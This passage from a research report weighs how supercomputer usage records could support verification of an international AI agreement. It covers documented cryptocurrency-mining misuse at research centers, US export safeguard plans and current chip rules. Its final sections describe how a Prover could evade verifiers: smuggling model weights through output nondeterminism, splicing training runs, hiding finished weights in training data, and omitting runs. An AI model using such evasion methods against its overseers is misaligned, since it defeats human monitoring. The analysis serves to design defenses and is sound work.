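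The upper limit is more useful for ruling jobs out. On Perlmutter, 70.5% of the jobs that Cankur and colleagues studied used a single four-GPU node. In two days, four A100s can perform at most about 2.2 × 10^20 operations, over 400 times fewer than in the example above. A Verifier looking for large training runs could rule out such a job regardless of what the job had imported, unless it was part of a long chain of jobs.

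## Recorded cases of deliberate misuse and concealment

Few of the programs in those experiments belonged to people with something to hide. Official reports and established news outlets confirm only a handful of cases in which someone used a real scientific supercomputer for an undeclared purpose. Most involved cryptocurrency mining, in which computers repeat a deliberately demanding calculation to verify transactions and earn new coins.

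Mining cryptocurrency on a supercomputer loses money for whoever pays for the machine, but it is profitable for someone who gets the computing for free. In the two cases with published figures, the coins were worth about 5–7% and 12% of what the computing cost.

These cases are mainly useful for showing how the centers discovered the misuse and how much control the people who committed it had over the records. An account holder can lie about a job's purpose but can't normally change the center's logs. An intruder uses someone else's account and sometimes takes control of the whole system. An administrator may be able to change the logs directly, as a treaty party could.

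### The researcher who mined bitcoin at two US centers

The best-documented case involves supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014*, from the NSF's Office of Inspector General, describes a researcher who used over $150,000 worth of computing at two universities to mine bitcoins worth between $8,000 and $10,000.

According to NSF OIG's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), staff at one center noticed unusual behavior in a researcher's valid account one weekend, involving an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and considered whether someone had stolen the account. The researcher told them the processes were part of his research, but the center later determined that the processes were mining bitcoin.

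The center warned the other NSF supercomputing centers, and one of them found mining under the same account. The researcher's university then investigated and found mining of another currency, Litecoin, on its machines. Apparently only one of the three institutions had noticed the mining without a warning.

One researcher claimed to have been running tests, which neither of the two centers had authorized. Both universities reported that he may have tried to conceal his activity. The centers froze the accounts of his entire research group, and NSF suspended him from federal awards.

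Prosecution was harder because, according to NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014), investigators lacked the evidence to establish criminal intent. The closeout memorandum also cites too little evidence of unauthorized access, which is unsurprising, since the centers had given the researcher an account. The investigators recommended barring him from federal awards for three years, and NSF eventually agreed to a voluntary exclusion and community service. A treaty could avoid this difficulty by making a false declaration a violation in itself, even if the person had permission to use the computers.

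According to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018), an auction of the bitcoins returned almost $820,000 to NSF, over five times the estimated cost of the computing.

### The Harvard dogecoin case

Much less is known about a case at Harvard in February 2014. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for 'Dogecoin' Mining Operation* is based on an internal email, in which the head of research computing told users that someone had set up a mining operation on the university's Odyssey cluster to take part in a contest. The university permanently banned the person from its research computing facilities.

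Officials declined to comment further, and the newspaper does not report how much computing the person used, what the jobs were supposed to be, or how staff found out. The email mentions "significant resources", so staff may have noticed the load on the machine, but this is a guess.

### Employees at Sarov and CSIRO

Two other cases involved employees of the institutions that owned the computers. The Russian Federal Nuclear Center in the closed city of Sarov announced in February 2018 that employees had tried to use its equipment to mine cryptocurrency. Its supercomputer was on a network isolated from the internet. According to ForkLog's *Nuclear Scientists Arrested in Russia for 'Bitcoin Mining Plot'*, which repeats Russian news reports, an attempt to connect the machine to the internet alerted the security department.

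The employees may have been mining for months by then. A court press office said the mining began in May 2017 on unused work computers that the employees reached through the institute's local network, according to Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019). A defense lawyer quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019) said the employees had written software to avoid detection and had mined some bitcoins before anyone caught them.

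The court convicted three employees. *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reported that one was sentenced to three years and three months in a penal colony. Another received a suspended sentence and a fine, and the third only a fine. The estimated damage was just over a million rubles, or about $15,600.

The other case happened at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The agency hired a contractor in January 2018 to work on data archiving and software support, and he used his access to mine cryptocurrency on two of its supercomputers. iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer* reports that he ran 2,903 command scripts and made $9,422 in just over a month. CSIRO put the cost of the lost capacity at $76,668.

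CSIRO called the police after detecting a "serious impairment" of its systems, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020). The man, a contractor, confessed almost immediately after a search of his home in March 2018. He later pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to 15 months, to be served in the community, including 300 hours of community service.

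These two cases come closest to that of an administrator who controls the records, but neither fully matches it. The contractor had more access than an ordinary user and changed data without permission. The charges at Sarov included using a professional position to gain illegal access to information. But no published account describes any of these people running or falsifying the usage records. They were also acting against their employers, who had good reason to investigate. Under a treaty, the employer could itself be hiding the work, and its administrators could be following instructions.

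### The 2020 intrusions in Europe

In May 2020, intruders broke into academic supercomputers in several European countries. Centers near Munich, in Jülich and in Dresden took machines offline or disconnected them from the internet, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*. In the UK, the intrusions mainly affected ARCHER, the predecessor of ARCHER2.

News reports that the 2020 attacks on academic computing centers were a wave of illicit cryptocurrency mining are only partly confirmed. EGI (2020), a federation of European research computing centers, said that mining software had affected the machines "in some instances". According to Infosecurity Magazine, EGI's security team described two possibly related incidents in which an attacker used stolen login credentials to move between academic data centers and mine on their processors. However, a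 spokesperson for the University of Edinburgh, which hosted the ARCHER supercomputer, told reporters that it was incorrect to link its incident to mining, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020).

Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath after intruders reached a smaller machine called Balena, is also skeptical about the motive. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026), he says he thinks the mining may well have been camouflage, and that people without access to classified information still don't know what the attack was. None of the accounts gives the amount of computing taken.

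Usage records don't seem to have helped uncover the attack. Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020) say in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* that the manufacturer, Cray/HPE, found traces of it after a warning from another center. According to Davenport, the warning went from Jülich to Cray in Germany, then to Cray in the UK, and then to ARCHER. ARCHER's monthly statistics look normal, with utilization of 83% in April, 80% in May and 82% in June, although the May figure presumably excludes the time when the machine was offline.

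The intruders might also have been able to alter the usage records. According to a message that circulated among UK centers, an intruder had gained full administrator rights and had probably brought a toolkit for altering log files. Nobody has reported changes to the usage records.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to tampering with the records, and outsiders were responsible. They had to take control of someone else's system, and they left traces that staff at other centers could look for.

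### What exposed the misuse

None of the published accounts says that a software usage record was what first revealed the problem.

| Case | Who was responsible | Stated purpose | Computing taken | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two NSF-funded centers | Account holder | Research, also "tests" | Over $152,000 | Foreign network connection at one center, which warned the other |
| Harvard, 2014 | A member of the university | Not published | Not published | Not published |
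| Sarov, 2017–2018 | Three employees | Not published | Damage of over a million rubles | Reportedly an attempt to connect to the internet |
| CSIRO, 2018 | Support contractor | Not published | A$76,668 | Impaired systems |
| ARCHER, 2020 | Intruders | None, used stolen accounts | Not published | Warning from another center, passed on by the manufacturer |

Usage records might still have revealed the mining. The centers may not have had detailed tracking at the time, and the NSF and Harvard cases date from before XALT was in wide use. Centers that did collect such records probably used them for monthly statistics and didn't check them each day for strange programs. A mining program with an unfamiliar name would also have been hard to notice among the legitimate jobs that a center can't identify.

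Records were probably more useful once staff had a suspect. The second NSF center found the mining after it learned whose account to examine, and somebody must have used some kind of records to estimate the cost. A Verifier with a tip from another source could use a scheduler's log the same way, if the log was genuine.

The signs that exposed these people would be less useful against a Prover. Miners have to contact an outside network to collect their reward, which probably explains the connections in the NSF and Sarov cases. An AI training run doesn't need to contact an outside network while it is running. At CSIRO, the mining slowed machines that other people were using. A data center that a Prover built for its own project might have no other users to complain about a slowdown.

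An undeclared training run would be much larger, though. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, running 5,000 AI chips for 90 days would cost $21.6 million, about 140 times the estimated cost in the NSF case. That much activity would be hard to hide from the data center's staff, but they would be working for the Prover.

### Why the known cases give no rate of evasion

All of these people were caught except the intruders, and even their activity was discovered. The list therefore omits anyone who mined without being noticed.

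The list also leaves out cases that a center discovered and kept quiet. If *N* is the true number of cases, *d* the share that centers detect, and *p* the share of detected cases that become public, the expected number of public cases is *Ndp*. Suppose centers detect half of all misuse and one detected case in ten becomes public. Five public cases would then suggest about 100 in total. If centers detect only one case in twenty, the same five would suggest about 1,000. (These percentages are invented, because nobody has published real ones.)

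Whether a case becomes public seems to depend heavily on circumstances. The NSF case became public because the inspector general reports to Congress, and the Sarov and CSIRO cases because they went to court. The Harvard case is known from an internal email. TechRadar reported that none of the centers affected in 2020 had yet published details. The Sarov institute said there had been similar attempts at other Russian companies with large amounts of computing power, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*.

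The list of first signs is biased for the same reason. Someone who opens a foreign connection or slows down a shared machine is more likely to get caught than someone who does neither. The cases therefore show how centers caught these people, but not how well network monitoring or complaints about performance work in general.

The NSF case does not give a reliable detection rate, even though one of the three institutions noticed the mining without help. If none had noticed, there would have been no case to report. One out of three is therefore the lowest result that could have become public, and the true detection rate could be close to zero. Once the first center warned the others, they also had no further chance to find the mining by themselves.

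A center could measure how often it detects misuse by planting test jobs, as NERSC did to check for lost import records. A trusted team would run disguised programs without telling the staff who monitor the machine, then count how many the staff caught. If the staff caught 27 out of 30, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. The result would apply only to the disguises the team had thought of, but it would include undetected programs, which the public cases can't.

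### What centers did afterwards

After the 2020 attacks, the centers mostly improved their login security. Simpson and colleagues report that ARCHER's staff replaced every user's password and key, changed the administrators' credentials, restored some file systems to their pre-attack state, and scanned others for compromised files. They also added monitoring for malicious activity and began requiring both a password and a key to log in.

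In May 2020, the ARCHER helpdesk recorded 2,476 self-service requests, up from 226 in April, mainly because users had to replace their credentials. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) describe similar changes on Isambard, a regional UK machine, although its staff had found no evidence that the intruders had got in. Staff there also wrote security training material for new users. At Bath, Davenport concluded that centers needed to rethink how they install software updates, and that the UK needed better emergency communication. He says the first warning to reach Bath had a "weak subject line", and a spam filter caught some later messages.

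These measures make it harder to steal an account, but they would not stop a researcher from misusing a valid one. Jakobsche and Ciorba suggest watching for a sudden change in the programs an account runs, which could be a sign of misuse or stolen credentials. They cite the Harvard, Sarov and NSF cases and the 2020 attacks as reasons for better software identification, and Jakobsche and colleagues cite the same four in their paper on SIREN.

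A researcher who switched from a physics program to a bitcoin miner would probably stand out in such a system, but so would one who had just started a new project. Jakobsche and Ciorba did not test the idea.

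## Exported supercomputers under monitored-use conditions

In almost all of those cases, the machine's owner wanted the misuse to stop. A government that exports a supercomputer has a harder problem, because the foreign owner may be the one misusing it. From the 1980s, the United States required some foreign buyers of supercomputers to promise that they would use the machines only for approved work. Under stricter conditions, buyers also had to log that work and let US officials inspect the logs. This is probably the closest any state has come to checking what another country's supercomputers were running.

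The conditions were thorough on paper, but officials seem to have done very little to check whether buyers kept to them.

### Bombs, codes and the arrangement with Japan

Nuclear weapon designers use supercomputers to simulate explosions, and intelligence agencies use them to break codes. *Export Controls* (1998), one of two reports with that title by the General Accounting Office (Congress's audit agency), lists both uses among the US government's worries, along with conventional weapons and military operations. But nuclear weapons were the only use for which officials had worked out how particular countries might benefit and how fast a computer they would need.

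The Department of Energy finished that study in June 1998 and concluded that the benefit depended on the design of the weapon and, even more, on how much good test data a country had to compare its simulations with. China's program had the most to gain, especially if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of mid-range machines than before, because they had just collected data from their tests in May. Russia had tested so much that it would gain less, and a country building its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers. An inspector therefore couldn't have judged the danger from a list of programs alone, because the same simulation might be valuable to weapon designers in one country and nearly useless to those in another.

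Conditions on American supercomputers would also have achieved little if buyers could get similar machines elsewhere without those conditions. Since 1984, the United States and Japan had coordinated their export controls under the "Supercomputer Regime". According to GAO, three Japanese companies were the only global competitors to the American manufacturers, so the two governments could control most of the world's supply.

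### What a buyer signed

The conditions came in a document called a security safeguard plan, which the buyer had to sign before the Commerce Department would issue an export license. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a web page from the late 2000s by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out the standard version. It applied to "Tier 3" countries, a group that included China, India, Pakistan and Russia. The buyer made these promises:

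| Subject | What the buyer promised |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To use the computer only for activities that BIS had approved, and never for nuclear explosives, missiles or drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, chemical or biological weapons plants, certain nuclear facilities, or unauthorized national security work |
| Location | Not to resell or move the computer without written permission |
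| Upgrades | Not to increase its rated performance without permission |
| Building | To keep it in a secure facility, protected against theft and intruders |
| Software | To run software that admitted only authorized people, detected break-in attempts, limited use, established who was accountable for it, and generated logs |
| Programs | To have security staff inspect programs as necessary and remove any that broke the conditions |
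| Logs | To have the same staff inspect the logs as far as necessary and keep them for at least two years |
| Users | To approve every user, control all accounts, and change passwords often and at unpredictable times |
| Nationality | To keep out citizens of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria unless the US government agreed |
| Remote access | To allow none without permission from BIS, and to keep an audit trail of any remote users it approved |
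| Breaches | To report any actual or suspected security breach to the exporter immediately |
| Inspection | To admit US officials at short notice and let them examine the programs, the logs and the list of users |

The condition on software comes closest to the tracking that scientific centers do. The plan didn't specify what a log had to contain, so an ordinary scheduler's log would probably have been enough. The software also had to protect the accounting system and the operating system against tampering. But the buyer's own administrators ran both systems, so this mainly protected against outsiders and ordinary users.

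The inspection condition went further than scientific centers normally do. US officials could analyze any program that had run on the computer and compare it with the approved uses. This would have helped them identify programs with misleading file names, but probably not military use of programs that also had civilian uses. For example, a program that simulates shock waves in metal can be legitimate, and an inspector might need the input files to tell whether someone had used it to design a weapon.

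The plan distinguished people who could run their own programs from those who could only use an approved one. It defined "computational access" as the ability to create, load or execute a program, including any administrator's powers. A bank clerk who entered transactions into approved software didn't have it. BIS advised license applicants that a buyer whose remote users had full computational access might need a separate addendum for each remote site, usually signed by someone responsible for the site. One plan was enough for a large corporation whose remote users could run only certain business software.

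About 90% of licenses for Tier 3 countries came with the standard plan. Most commercial buyers only had to certify it. For riskier buyers, the government could choose from up to 36 additional conditions under the regulations of the late 1990s. These included inspecting the logs every day and having an independent consultant audit the computer's use every quarter.

### Whether anyone read the logs

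The buyer's security staff, the exporter and the US government could all have checked the logs. The buyer was checking itself, so the plan's value depended mostly on the other two.

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the companion to the report on security risks, Commerce officials said they "may have reviewed computer logs in the past" but no longer did so. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded the safeguard plans as ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

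Exporters were a poor choice to monitor how customers used their computers. A company that reported a customer would probably lose later sales to that customer, and perhaps to others in the same country. Some exporters didn't know who was using their machines. GAO found that one company had sold computers to foreign firms that resold them to users the company couldn't identify. Another had listed the "end use" of several computers as "resale".

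The government visited some sites for what it called post-shipment verifications. Embassy staff made 20 visits for digital computers in three years, and special teams from Washington made another 19 in 1997. The visits could confirm that a computer was where it was supposed to be, which would have revealed a stolen or resold machine. But the officials had no computer-specific training, and experts from the Energy Department's laboratories said it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing. To find out, specialists would have had to examine its internal data, which GAO called costly and intrusive.

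The cost is less of an obstacle now. ARCHER2's software matches millions of job-step names to programs each month, and an inspector could run similar software on a copy of the log. But this works only if the log is genuine, and in this case the buyer kept it.

The auditors also asked government agencies about violations, and the agencies had no evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded an American machine. This is weak evidence that no such upgrades happened, because there were so few checks.

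### The Indian Cray

India's Cray X-MP/14 was supervised much more closely than the later standard plan required, which left daily supervision to the buyer. The US government agreed to the sale in 1987, for weather forecasting, on strict conditions, and the machine then stayed under direct US security until 1994.

Weather forecasting is also one of the easiest uses to supervise. A forecasting center runs the same few models at fixed times every day, so an unfamiliar program or a long unexplained job should stand out. It would not stand out at a university, where people write new programs all the time.

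It is unclear how the Americans checked individual jobs, or whether they read the logs at all. The case is good evidence that a government will accept foreign supervision of a computer it badly wants, but it does not show whether the supervision would have caught a weapons calculation.

The arrangement also covered only one machine. India built its own series of supercomputers, called Param, out of American microprocessors. US Energy Department officials thought these could reach about 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit in the export rules), but GAO reported that the officials could not get access to the machines to test them. American companies also exported 19 high-performance computers to India between January 1996 and September 1997 without individual licenses. By then, an Indian weapon designer who wanted to avoid foreign inspectors could have used another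 computer.

### How the 1996 change shrank the system

Those 19 exports needed no license because the US government had relaxed its rules in January 1996. Civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license. Military buyers, and those suspected of helping to spread weapons of mass destruction, still needed a license for computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more. Buyers in most of Western Europe no longer needed a license, an exemption that only Japan had before.

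Commerce approved 395 licenses in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997. Over about two years, almost 96% of American high-performance computer exports went out without a license. Safeguard plans were license conditions, so the buyers of these computers had no plan to follow. Most of the machines went to friendly countries that the government had little wish to monitor, but the change also covered China and Russia.

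Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military. This could be hard to tell in China without information that only the US government had. Congress partly reversed the change in a law for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and the government then had ten days to object. Commerce also had to visit every such computer after delivery.

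### China and the one completed check

China had refused such visits since the early 1980s and agreed to them only in June 1998. A select committee of the US House of Representatives called the agreement "wholly inadequate" in its 1999 report on China's acquisition of American technology. China regarded American requests as non-binding and could choose when a visit took place or refuse it. A Chinese ministry would carry out the check, and US embassy staff could attend only by invitation. China would not allow visits more than six months after the computer arrived.

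Even if American specialists had attended and read every log, the last condition would have limited them to the first six months of use. A buyer could have run weather models for that period, passed the inspection and then started weapons work. Requiring buyers to keep logs for longer would not have helped unless someone could return to read them.

By 12 November 1998, officials had completed one check, and another was pending. By the committee's count, China may have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996, only 23 of them under individual licenses. The agreement didn't cover computers that had arrived before it took effect or that civilian buyers had received without a license, so it excluded most of the 603. The committee concluded that the permitted visits could establish where a computer was, but not how anyone was using it.

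Countries other than China also objected. US staff could not enter a site in Israel. Britain, France and Germany did not let US officials carry out checks, but did the checks themselves and sent the results to Washington. This is reasonable between allies, but it would be much less useful if the government doing the checks were the one under suspicion.

### Machines that went to the wrong place

In other cases, export controls failed before anyone could have kept a usage log. GAO reports that exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law over sales to Arzamas-16 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. (Arzamas-16 was the Soviet-era name for Sarov, where employees later tried to mine cryptocurrency.) US authorities were also investigating a sale by Silicon Graphics to Russia's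 other main weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70.

A Chinese case from the same period shows how easily a buyer could invent a civilian identity. In December 1996, a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a state scientific institute in China. Before delivery, somebody resold it to the "Changsha Science and Technology Institute", supposedly an educational body. A US export enforcement official became suspicious and asked the embassy in Beijing about the buyer. The Chinese trade ministry first denied any military connection, but later said that the institute didn't exist and that the real buyer was a company with military ties. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

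Questions about the buyer's identity were enough to expose this diversion without an inspection of the computer. But they would not reveal that a genuine weather center was also running a few weapons calculations at night.

### Safeguards that might have worked better

The select committee also looked at technical ways to monitor or limit use. American developers had four of them in advanced development in 1994.

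The first was a version of Unix that would run only programs approved in advance. The committee thought it most suitable for weather centers, banks, oil companies and car manufacturers, which use a fairly stable set of programs. It would have been a nuisance at a research center. If the approved list had included a general tool such as Python, users could have run almost anything they could write in it.

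Another proposal was a "black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, that manufacturers would build into the computer. It might use write-once storage, so the owner couldn't edit the log. This addressed the biggest weakness of the safeguard plans, but the owner could still have fed the recorder false information.

"Meltdown" software would have made the computer stop working unless the manufacturer updated it at fixed times. This would have given the exporting country some leverage even though the software couldn't detect misuse, because a buyer who refused an inspection could have lost the use of the machine.

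The committee considered automated auditing tools very promising. They would have searched the huge logs for the few entries that deserved an expert's attention. They had much the same purpose as the classifiers that researchers later tested on scientific jobs, and would presumably have had the same trouble with false alarms.

None of the four had proved cheap, sensitive enough to detect most illegal use, and hard for a determined opponent to get around. Officials doubted that they would come into wide use soon.

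The committee found similar gaps at the American nuclear weapons laboratories, where foreign scientists sometimes used the computers. The laboratories did not rate their machines in MTOPS, and many had trouble converting their own measurements. At one national laboratory, foreign users had access to a computer well above the control threshold without the required license. The laboratories had no system to monitor which programs these visitors ran, so they could not show that they were complying with the law. They were wealthy institutions with security departments and skilled computer staff, and an ordinary foreign buyer is unlikely to have done better without help.

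### The argument over decontrol

The Commerce Department called the old policy "a relic of the Cold War". It argued mainly that computers were becoming too fast, too cheap and too common to control. A 1995 Stanford University study commissioned by Commerce and the Defense Department concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Commerce also argued that access to computers was not a "choke point" for making weapons, because many military calculations could run on ordinary machines and a country needed much more than a fast computer to improve its forces.

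GAO objected that the Stanford study gave no empirical evidence for its claim about controllability. The study said that the cost of preventing leaks had become intolerable, but did not estimate the cost. It also did not assess what countries such as China could do with the computers, although this was part of its assignment. Commerce cited only the same study when GAO asked for other research to support the department's position. The Defense Department's own list of critical technologies contradicted the "choke point" argument.

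The auditors also doubted that buyers had good alternatives. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in Tier 3 countries, and the computers that China, India and Russia built themselves were slower and few in number.

But a machine at Los Alamos supported Commerce's case. In April 1998, staff there built a computer called Avalon from 70 ordinary processors in four days, for $150,000. It was rated at 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times the limit for license-free sales to civilian buyers in China. Experts from industry and government had agreed the previous October that such clusters could not replace a real supercomputer for many military problems, at least without years of work on the software. That was a fair point at the time, but most supercomputers are now built from large numbers of fairly standard processors.

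The auditors seem to have been right that the government had not done the necessary analysis, and Commerce seems to have been right about where the technology was going. Neither could say whether monitoring worked, because the government had hardly tried it.

Commerce's argument applies less well to today's largest AI projects, which need thousands of specialized chips from a few manufacturers. Nobody can assemble the equivalent from office computers in four days.

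### What US rules require now

In April 2006, the government moved the requirement for safeguard plans into the instructions for license applications (Supplement No. 2 to part 748 of the Export Administration Regulations). The requirement is probably still there, but it applies only to high-performance computers that need a license, and newer rules for AI chips rely on different conditions.

One of these rules, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse. Exporters must provide several certifications, including one about customer checks and remote-access safeguards, which resembles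 the conditions on users and remote access in the old plans. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) introduced a separate authorization for approved data centers abroad.

Until recently, a foreign company could rent computing power instead of buying a supercomputer. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS decided in 2009 that the export rules did not cover providing cloud computing, and confirmed this in 2014. The buyer of a licensed supercomputer needed permission to let anyone run programs on it remotely, but a data center not bound by that condition could rent out similar computing power to a Chinese company.

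A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Under the rule's main test, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that were already providing such computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license.

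"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia A100 has a rating of 312 × 16 = 4,992, so the threshold is about 2,400 chips. The faster H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760. Linked data centers count as one, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings.

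The rule apparently does not require providers to keep or disclose records of what their customers run. None of the four main changes that Morrison Foerster list requires this, and the only reporting duty among them concerns chip shipments to American-owned companies in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centers must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who owns or controls them.

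A provider will still need records to know whether it is above the threshold. Its billing data or scheduler logs would probably be enough, since the test depends on who the customers are and how much computing they get. A data center that provides 700 H100s to Chinese companies is below the threshold and one that provides 800 is above it, whether the customers are training a language model or forecasting the weather. The old safeguard plans also restricted what people did with the computer, which was much harder to check.

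The test also depends on what the exporter knows, which could discourage companies from looking closely at their customers. The export regulations already partly address this by counting deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

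## What verification proposals ask for and what carries over

Exporters can apply the November 2026 rule by counting a data center's chips and finding out who its customers are. An AI agreement would probably need more, because the same chips can forecast the weather or train a prohibited model. Several research groups have worked out how a Verifier might distinguish such uses. Their designs assume an operator who wants to cheat and has a government's resources. Some of what supercomputing centers have learned would still help against such an operator, but much of it wouldn't.

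### What a Verifier would have to establish

When the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities, it distinguishes between two requirements for a state's declaration, correctness and completeness. Baker and colleagues adapted this distinction into four claims, which they call subgoals.

| Claim to check | How a Prover could get around it | Nearest equivalent at a scientific center |
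|---|---|---|
| 1A: Declared work happened as declared | Describe a training run that never took place, or took place differently | Matching job names to programs |
| 1B: Declared work follows the rules | Declare a model honestly and hope nobody notices that it lacks a required safety test | Comparing a project's jobs with its allocation |
| 2A: Known clusters did no other large-scale work | Leave a training run out of the declaration | Comparing logged node-hours with capacity |
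| 2B: There are no undeclared large clusters | Assemble chips in secret | None, because a center knows which machines it owns |

A Prover needs to defeat only one of these checks. Suppose a Verifier would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a secret cluster only 30% of the time (invented figures). A sensible Prover would build the secret cluster, and better checks on declarations would achieve nothing. Supercomputing records can't help with secret clusters, so whatever a treaty borrows from the centers applies only to machines the Verifier already knows about.

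Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to support the claims. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, either taps on the network cables or sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people and could start soonest. They are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The technical methods can probably be circumvented until researchers make much more progress.

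*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses many of the same methods and estimates how long each would take to develop. Scher and Thiergart thought that data centers could start keeping detailed registries of chip use within a year. They estimated that checking the registered work by re-running parts of it would take one to five years to develop, partly because both sides would have to trust the facility that did the re-running. Record-keeping, which supercomputing centers have the most experience with, therefore seems easier to set up than re-running.

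They also point out that an inspector who is allowed to read all the code needs no new hardware, but a government might guard that code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A newer design avoids relying on the Prover's own records. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a device on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The device calculates a cryptographic hash of the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the data.

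Later, the Verifier picks some hashes and challenges the Prover to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would re-run the work behind it. If the Prover had altered the stored data, the facility would detect the change because the hash would be different. A passive splitter in the optical fiber gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier receives, so the Prover can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Neither side has to trust a processor the other built.

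The device must also stop the Prover from hiding messages in traffic that looks legitimate. It overwrites the adjustable fields in each packet's header, using random numbers that both sides contribute to, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no information.

This still leaves a large gap, because a re-run of a language model may not match the original exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a Prover could use the tolerated differences to hide about 0.1 bits in each token of output. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full load, that comes to about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They think operators could close most of this gap by making the model's output exactly reproducible, which some developers have already done.

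The device is meant to stop results from getting out. It does not directly detect undeclared work inside the cluster. It is useless if the building has another outside connection, so someone would have to monitor the site physically.

### Re-running a sample of declared work

Both of the broader proposals include partial re-execution to check that declared work is real. During training, the Prover saves snapshots of the model's weights, called checkpoints, along with the data, code, settings and random seeds. The Verifier picks two neighboring checkpoints at random, loads the earlier one in a trusted facility, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result is close enough to the later checkpoint.

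If a share *f* of the declared segments is false and the Verifier re-runs *k* of them, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *f* = 0.01 and *k* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The table assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. Its third row uses the figures from Cankaya and colleagues' example, which concerns misreported traffic records.

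| What the Prover did | Segments re-run | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified 1% of declared segments | 300 | 95% |
| Falsified 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| Falsified 0.1% | 3,200 | 96% |
| Falsified one segment in 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| Left a whole training run out of the declaration | Any number | 0% |

The length of the run makes almost no difference to these odds, so the Verifier doesn't have to re-run many more segments to check a longer run. Suppose a Prover trains a model on 5,000 chips for 90 days, using 10.8 million chip-hours, and saves 10,000 checkpoints, or about one every 13 minutes. Re-running 300 of the segments between checkpoints takes 3% of the original computing, or 324,000 chip-hours. A trusted cluster of 500 similar chips could do this in 27 days. With 100,000 checkpoints, the same 300 checks would take less than three days, but at a terabyte per checkpoint the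 Prover would have to store 100 petabytes.

A matching re-run also doesn't prove that the Prover did the work as described. Baker and colleagues discuss a trick in which the Prover joins the records of two different training runs and presents them as one. Only the segment at the join is false, so a random sample would probably miss it. They suggest running a test that takes less compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

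In another trick, the "training" code copies finished weights that the Prover has hidden in the training data, instead of training a model. The Verifier's re-run would match perfectly because it would use the same code. Defenses include choosing the order of the training data at random and checking that each checkpoint has memorized the data it has just seen. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defenses.

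The last row of the table shows a more basic limitation. The Verifier can only pick segments from runs that the Prover declared, and those segments match when re-run, just as they would for an honest Prover. The Verifier could re-run all the declared work and still learn nothing about a run that the Prover left out.

### Accounting for the remaining time

To find omitted work, the Verifier has to compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done. This is the "compute accounting" that Scher and Thiergart describe, and it resembles the comparison between ARCHER2's software table and the machine's capacity. But the Verifier would need evidence from outside the scheduler's log, because the log doesn't record work started without the scheduler.

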